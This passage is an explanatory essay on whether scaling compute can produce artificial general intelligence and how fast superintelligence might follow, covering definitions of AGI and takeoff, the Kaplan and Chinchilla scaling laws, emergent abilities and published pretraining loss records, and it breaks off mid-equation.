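# Can scaling alone reach artificial general intelligence, and would superintelligence follow quickly?

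## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far surpasses humans across virtually all such tasks. Most arguments about the future of AI involve two claims. The scaling claim is that more computing power and data, applied to the methods AI companies already use, are enough to produce AGI. The takeoff claim is that once AGI exists, superintelligence follows within months or a few years. Researchers call the period between AGI and superintelligence "takeoff".

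The scaling claim is about what it takes to build a machine of a certain ability, while the takeoff claim is about how fast AI improves once such machines exist. Either could be true without the other. People often hold both, believing that bigger data centres will lead to AGI and that AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence, but the man who first set out the takeoff claim did not believe that scaling alone was enough.

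### Where the claims came from

That man was the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, in a passage that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes near the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". But Good (1965) also wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing the first one would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, though he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

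The scaling claim took its present form about half a century later. In a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the machine learning pioneer Sutton (2019) described a pattern across 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but those programs were then overtaken by a general method that could use far more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation, and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

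A year later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern admitted to expecting the gains from size to flatten before that point. When they didn't, Gwern took this as support for the old and unpopular idea that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale.

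### Four ways to combine them

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, comes close to accepting both claims. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he calls it quite plausible that massively scaled-up versions of current systems could automate all or almost all of AI research. If they did, the AI researchers would soon find whatever current methods still lack.

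Good rejected the idea that scaling alone could reach AGI but still expected an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo offers a modern reason to hold both beliefs. If AGI requires new ideas that take many years to find, computer chips will accumulate in the meantime, and the first working method will probably use them inefficiently. A late AGI could then have the fastest takeoff.

One can also accept the scaling claim and reject the takeoff claim. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI soon but expect the world to change slowly afterward. On their view, AI that automates research makes it modestly faster, or merely keeps it from stagnating. Cotra is describing beliefs about timing, not methods, but the view is compatible with the scaling claim. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026),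 a Google DeepMind report, describes how progress could slow after AGI. If steady gains in ability need exponentially growing resources, progress beyond AGI is slow, however well the same approach worked up to that point.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. His argument counts against both claims. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail under real conditions to learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Extra chips do little to speed up the process, either on the way to AGI or beyond it.

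### How developers make and run a frontier model

To judge the scaling claim, we need to know what there is to scale. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units with a number called a weight on each connection. These weights, rather than rules written by people, determine how the network behaves. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake in training.

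Most of that adjustment has traditionally happened in pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its pretraining loss is a measure of how badly it does on text it has not seen:

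$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the formula averages over $N$ tokens. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.39. At one in two, the loss would be about 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions, but it does not show which tasks the model can do.

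Post-training follows pretraining, and its most important part for this debate is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check of the answer, which lets developers train at large scale without paying people to judge each attempt.

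Using the finished model is called inference. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This takes more computation for each question and gives better answers on hard problems. As well as scaling up training, developers can therefore improve performance by using more computation to answer each question, which is called inference scaling.

All these stages use "compute", which means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training or running a model. By Gwern's figure, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. For most of the past decade, progress came largely from increasing training compute. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when running the model, although larger pretraining runs still help.

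### What counts as "scaling alone"?

Whether that shift counts for or against the scaling claim depends on which of three things the claim means.

In its strictest sense, "scaling alone" means training a larger model on more data with more compute, while changing nothing else about the recipe. Gwern's scaling hypothesis comes closest to this, though even Gwern called GPT-3's approach old and flawed and expected better ones to help. This version is the easiest to test, because it only requires observing what happens as pretraining is scaled up, but the leading companies no longer limit themselves to it.

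On a looser reading, "scaling alone" means scaling the present paradigm as a whole. Developers keep neural networks and scale every stage, including reinforcement learning and the length of the model's reasoning, without any new idea about how systems learn. Kokotajlo has this in mind when picturing current systems trained on orders of magnitude more practice tasks, many of them far longer than today's. But what counts as the present paradigm changes over time. In 2020, large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought would have been a new idea. So a critic who said then that GPT-3's recipe would never be enough and an enthusiast who says now that today's recipe is enough could both turn out to be right.

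The broadest reading covers any progress that mostly follows compute, including new algorithms. Sutton's essay fits this reading, because the winning methods it describes were often new at the time but shared an ability to use more computation. People who hold this view often measure progress in *effective compute*, which multiplies raw compute by the gains from algorithmic progress (improvements that reach the same performance with less compute). Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Without the algorithms it is 3.75. The same year of progress is therefore a tenfold scale-up if algorithmic gains count as scaling, but roughly a fourfold scale-up plus a good deal of invention if they don't.

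The broad reading is hard to refute, since almost any breakthrough will have used a lot of chips. The present-paradigm reading is the one worth arguing about, but Kokotajlo's scenario is hard to classify even under that reading. In his scenario, scaling produces an automated researcher, which then finds the missing ideas. Scaling alone would have led to AGI without supplying all the ideas AGI needs, and the feedback loop that people usually expect after AGI would have started before it.

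### What counts as AGI?

AGI is commonly defined by comparison with a typical human. Google (2025) defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set it at the level of the median human, and equate this with "Competent AGI" on an earlier Google DeepMind scale. But the two are not quite the same. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates that scale, with "competent" meaning at least the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults and "expert" meaning the 90th. The median human cannot practise law, so matching the median lawyer is a much higher standard.

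*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, and scores the results on a scale where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Language models drafted the RAND report, and researchers checked it.

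OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a contractual definition, which counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Forecasters who want a more precise definition often describe the work a system could do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has a milestone called Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Other forecasters consider only AI research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a "superhuman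 AI researcher", which can do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A system might meet that definition while being mediocre at much else, and this might not matter for the takeoff claim.

AI abilities don't improve together, so systems won't meet all these bars at about the same time, and people have to choose among them. In 2025 AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, yet in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" that the best systems have now entered, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise finds no clear finish line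 and recommends watching specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research.

Forecast dates for AGI depend heavily on the definition used. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, both of which people loosely call AGI. The 69-year gap is partly about deployment, since full automation requires machines to be doing the jobs, not just able to do them.

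### What counts as superintelligence, and how long is takeoff?

Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest. David Chalmers, another philosopher, suggested something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses a less demanding definition, in which the AI must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

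Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that does the work perhaps ten times faster or more. That many experts would make up roughly an entire research field or a large corporation. They have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A system that only reaches expert level across many fields would fall between AGI and ASI, although Genewein and colleagues allow that it is arguably already a form of superintelligence.

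The same course of events can count as a fast takeoff under one set of definitions but not another. Suppose AI reaches the median human on most cognitive tasks in 2028 and matches top experts at virtually everything in 2031. In 2032 it passes the AI Futures threshold for superintelligence, and in 2034 it can outdo the ten-year army of experts. On Google DeepMind's definitions, takeoff lasts six years, from 2028 to 2034. Counting from TED-AI to the AI Futures threshold gives one year, from 2031 to 2032.

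This happens in real disagreements too. Cotra observes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to have a milder version in mind, which makes them appear to expect a longer takeoff than they do. Toner notes that some people declared AGI achieved as early as April 2025. If they were right, takeoff has already lasted more than a year and a half. Forecasts can also measure from a point before AGI. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of an "automated coder" and 60% within three. An automated coder need only replace a company's programmers.

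Partly to escape these problems, Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects on physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make per calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the classic "fast" view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken humans centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop also needs robots and chip factories, so it builds more gradually. Cotra's slow takeoff still leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years.

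## What do scaling laws predict, and what would count as diminishing returns?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's pretraining loss to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. To plan a far more expensive model, developers train many small ones, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the larger model's loss. Scaling laws are also the main quantitative evidence for the scaling claim, yet critics cite the same formulas as evidence that scaling is running out. Both sides can cite them accurately because the formulas predict steady improvement that requires steeply increasing resources.

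### The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the parameters that encode the vocabulary. They found that the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage:

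$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C$ is compute, allocated optimally, and $C_c$ is a fitted constant. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made very little difference.

Text is partly unpredictable, since nobody can be sure of the first word of a letter before seeing it. Kaplan and colleagues therefore knew that the loss couldn't fall to zero, even though this formula, taken literally, allows it. They calculated that their trends would contradict each other, and so break down, at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3, which was announced a few months later, took more than a third of that amount.

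Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and put the missing floor into the formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly random. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for limited training data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The two penalties together are the *reducible loss*, the only part that scaling can remove.

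The two teams also disagreed about how to spend a larger budget. Kaplan's results suggested using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's suggested increasing both by about 3.2 times. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of its count and using small models, where those parameters are a large share of the total.

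Hoffmann's fit was also flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again, getting a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The original team had rounded its published values too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best answer. The old values implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected values imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's parameter counts differed from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%, but that using other counts barely changed the main results, including this ratio.

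### A worked example

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$. For Chinchilla that comes to about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Hoffmann's published formula gives it a loss of

$$1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94$$

after rounding. Only about 0.25 of this is reducible. Now multiply the compute by ten, making the model and the dataset each 3.2 times as large. The reducible loss falls to about 0.17 and the total to 1.86. On (geometric) average, the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. At the floor it would be 18.5%.

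The general rule comes from choosing the $N$ and $D$ that give the lowest loss for each budget. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, goes through the algebra, which gives

$$L - E \propto C^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, $\kappa$ is about 0.154. Ten times the compute then leaves $10^{-0.154}$, or 70%, of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/0.154}$, or about 90, times the compute. Under Kaplan's law, halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute.

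| Law | What shrinks | Floor | Effect of 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | None | −11% | about 1,000,000× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Reducible loss | 1.69 | −30% | about 90× |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss | 1.82 | −34% | about 49× |

The two figures describe different quantities, so they don't show that loss falls faster under Hoffmann's law than under Kaplan's. In Hoffmann's law, ninety times the compute halves only the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss, which is 0.25 of a total of 1.94. No amount of compute could halve the total, because the law sets a floor of 1.69. For a model of Chinchilla's size, Hoffmann's law predicts that ten times the compute would cut total loss by less than 4%, while Kaplan's predicts 11%.

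Leaving out the floor also explains much of why Kaplan's exponent is so small. The floor doesn't shrink, so total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the part above the floor. Pearce and Song generated simulated results from the refitted version of Hoffmann's law, restricted them to Kaplan's range of model sizes, counted parameters Kaplan's way, and fitted a curve with no floor. They got an exponent of 0.069, compared with the 0.057 Kaplan and colleagues had reported for training at a fixed batch size and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. So the two laws roughly agree on small models but diverge when extended to large ones.

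Under the refitted scaling law, reducible loss shrinks faster as models scale up, but the floor is higher, so Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.16 above it instead of 0.25.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People who say that scaling has hit diminishing returns may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the loss curve is flattening as the scaling law predicts, that loss is higher than the law predicts, or that lower loss no longer makes models more useful.

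The scaling law itself predicts that the loss curve will flatten. Starting from Chinchilla, three successive tenfold increases in compute would take the reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.17, then 0.12, then 0.09. Each step lowers the loss by less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that power laws mean diminishing returns, so finding them in a later model is not evidence against the scaling claim. Lu points out that the law counts operations, while developers pay for chips, electricity and time, so progress can stay affordable if operations keep getting cheaper. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the reducible loss would fall by a steady 30% or so each year, even though the curve would still flatten when plotted against compute.

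Results worse than the known power laws predict would be more damaging. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on Gwern's website, argues that "diminishing returns" should mean such a shortfall. To show one, someone has to fit the law before the large run, measure the loss on the same kind of text, and find that it exceeds the prediction by more than the law's usual error.

Even then, the cause might be how the developer spent the compute. Gopher was too large for its data, so its loss was higher than the same compute could have achieved. Some developers now deliberately accept a higher loss than their training compute could achieve. They train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The higher loss of these models is not evidence about whether scaling has stopped working.

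The formula's own errors are also large compared with the effects people are looking for. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that Hoffmann's formula described Hoffmann's data well when they fitted it to all the runs. When they fitted it only to the cheaper runs and used it to predict the expensive ones, the largest of which took 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit, it did worse. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a reason for some of its errors. The formula adds separate penalties for size and data, but in their measurements increasing both together helped more than this sum allows. Their version raises the sum of the penalties to a fitted power:

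$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

In their hardest test, on models larger than any used in the fit and trained on more data, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. An error of 5% is a serious problem because, in the worked example, ten times the compute lowered total loss by less than 4%. An error that large could hide a real shortfall or create the appearance of one. Any claim about whether the laboratories' actual runs are on the curve, which is the subject of the next section, therefore depends on how accurate the curve is.

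Under the third meaning, returns diminish if each reduction in loss adds fewer useful abilities, or if customers pay less for the abilities it adds. This could happen even if loss fell exactly as predicted. But Kaplan and colleagues suggested that near the floor, even a small drop in loss might significantly improve what a model can do. We can't use the loss formula to predict which will happen, because it has no term for abilities or revenue.

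### The verdict depends on the scale of measurement

Whether ability is rising faster or slower can depend on the scale used to measure it.

Chess shows this well, because its rating system has a precise meaning. Under the Elo system, if we ignore draws, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose that a chess program gains 100 points each time its compute doubles, and that it starts level with a fixed opponent. (The 100 points are invented for the example.)

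| Compute | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |
| 2× | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 4× | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8× | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 16× | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32× | 500 | 17.8 to 1 | 95% |

All three columns describe the same games, but they show different trends. With each doubling of compute, the rating rises by the same amount and the odds rise exponentially. The chance of winning gains 14 percentage points from the first doubling and only 4 from the fifth, and it seems to be approaching a limit. The horizontal axis also matters, because even the rating flattens when plotted against compute instead of doublings of compute.

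Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which behaves like the last column. The apparent size of an improvement in loss also depends on how it is measured. The tenfold step in the worked example removed less than 4% of the total loss but about 30% of the reducible loss.

No scale is correct for every purpose, so anyone who draws a conclusion from a bend in a curve needs to explain why its scale is the one that matters. For AGI, the natural measure is whether a system can do particular jobs to the required standard. If a task has a thousand steps and one mistake ruins it, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of success from almost zero to 37%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score by less than one percentage point.

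### Why loss does not fix abilities

Many of the tokens averaged into the loss are easy to predict or matter little, and only a tiny share show whether a model can do arithmetic. A formula for the average loss therefore doesn't tell us when a model will learn to add.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Wei and colleagues also found that the loss on six such tasks had been improving all along, even for models that scored no better than chance.

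In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given one example, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed a different design. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence that more scale couldn't help. More scale may not fix every failure, though, and even PaLM did no better than chance on dozens of other tasks.

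*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper led by Rylan Schaeffer, argued that the sudden jumps in ability came from researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model must get all of them right to score. If its accuracy on each step is 50%, it solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. As accuracy on each step improves smoothly, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers would show no jump.

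This explanation fits some cases but not all. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and called it at best incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where answers cannot be partly correct. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a more direct test, which replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with smoother measures, including the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold.

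Experiments that repeat the same training run give the clearest evidence that some jumps are real. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied public models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size that started from different random weights. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied at random. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten versions at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

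The team also found that the leap came when the model learned the right pattern of "attention", the mechanism it uses to select which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers copied that pattern into the version saved just before the leap, that version could do most of the task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise found that models differing only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. These results come from small models and simple tasks, so they don't show how often abilities arrive this way in frontier models.

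Both sides of the dispute can be partly right. A smooth loss curve may be the average of many sudden improvements, each too small to see. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, which is smooth in aggregate and doesn't show which inventions produced it. Even where a harsh metric creates the jump, that metric may still be the one that matters. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and anyone planning for when AI can do accounts needs to know when the whole answer will be right.

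Forecasting a model's abilities therefore requires more than the loss formula. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), task accuracy often follows a simple power law when the training setup is fixed. These laws often fail in realistic settings, where models come from different training pipelines and the tests are noisy. Post-training can also change task scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

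### Reading a wall off a benchmark

Some writers infer a limit on scaling directly from benchmark scores. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) uses MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Shukla plots accuracy against training compute as an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B at about $10^{24}$ operations and Claude 4.1 at about $10^{25}$. The curve levels off near 95%, and beyond $10^{27}$ operations it rises less than one percentage point for another tenfold increase in compute. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

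The wall comes from the method, because both the benchmark and the fitted curve have a ceiling. No model can score above 100% on MMLU-Pro, so scores that keep improving must eventually flatten. An S-shaped curve always levels off, and two anchor points are too few to show where. Shukla tried other families of curves and took their agreement at high compute as support, but the ones named in the paper all level off too.

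The calculation also uses 0.34, Hoffmann's exponent for model size, as the exponent for compute. The correct exponent is about 0.154. This error makes ten times the compute appear to remove 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%.

Another problem is that Shukla's paper treats a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI. Its curve reaches 90% at about $10^{25}$ operations, the compute it assigns to Claude 4.1. By that standard, scaling had already brought a commercial model to the edge of AGI, the opposite of what the paper concludes. It makes more sense to reject the standard, because an exam score is weak evidence of how well a model can do most of the tasks in any definition of AGI.

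Even with Shukla's numbers, how large the returns look depends on the scale. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute for what the paper calls "just five additional percentage points", but it also halves the number of mistakes. If accuracy is treated as a win rate in chess, that gain equals about 130 rating points, compared with 35 for going from 50% to 55%. The last few points may still be out of reach if some of the test's official answers are wrong, but that would be a limit of the test. Showing a limit of the models would require harder questions that they continue to fail as their compute grows.

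## Has pretraining run into diminishing returns?

Pretraining loss was still falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, according to figures the companies published. Many people had concluded in late 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall. The published figures rule out the simplest version of that claim, that loss had stopped falling, but they don't show how much of the decline came from added compute.

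### The reports of late 2024

By the end of 2024, GPT-4 was almost two years old, and no much larger model had clearly replaced it. Lee's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) described a year in which the leading companies released surprisingly strong smaller models, but no bigger model that was dramatically better than the previous best. News stories that autumn reported that the largest new models were disappointing. A few weeks later, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed out that governments were about to write laws assuming that bigger pretraining runs would produce the most capable models, just as growing evidence suggested that this approach might be reaching its limits.

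The news stories often mentioned scaling laws but rarely made clear whether the new models had a higher loss than the laws predicted or were just less useful than their developers had hoped.

Another, simpler reason for the lack of dramatic improvement was that most of the best models had not used much more compute than GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Under Hoffmann's law, tripling compute removes only about 16% of the reducible loss. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Over two and a half years, that is a 56-fold increase, which should remove about 46% of the reducible loss.

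Some very large training runs have disappointed. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming competitors' best models. But a developer can waste compute in many ways, so a weak large model is poor evidence of a general limit to scaling.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks it was probably meant to be GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

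Epoch AI attributes this to a change in the returns on compute spending, rather than to OpenAI giving up on scale. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get equal performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction in pretraining spending is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

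OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5. But these methods require many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and training tasks that take time to design. OpenAI was also short of time, since Anthropic's models had been consistently beating its own at coding. So it scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

On this account, GPT-5 is evidence that an extra dollar had become more useful when spent on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. That could happen even if pretraining was working as well as before. OpenAI's total use of compute was still growing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

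### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record as a first step towards common limits on AI development. Until then, outsiders could only guess at how pretraining was going. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the case for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data.

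The table gives some of the values. The two oldest are approximate and come from Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026). The rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Released | Loss | Probability of correct token |
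|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | 48% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. Apart from GPT-4.5, then, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

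People who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore right about the models OpenAI was releasing. But GPT-4.5, which came out in the middle of the flat stretch, had a clearly lower loss, about 3% below GPT-4o's. A scaling law would lead us to expect a small drop even from a very expensive model: Hoffmann's law predicted a fall of less than 4% from ten times Chinchilla's compute. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of text. OpenAI then went back to base models (the models that pretraining produces, before any post-training) that were worse at prediction and cheaper to build on. The flat stretch reflects that choice at least as much as what pretraining could do.

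### METR's two-line fit

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the record two days after OpenAI published it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

$$
\ell(t)=
\begin{cases}
a-0.022\,t & \text{if } t\le\tau\\
a-0.022\,\tau-0.156\,(t-\tau) & \text{if } t>\tau
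\end{cases}
$$

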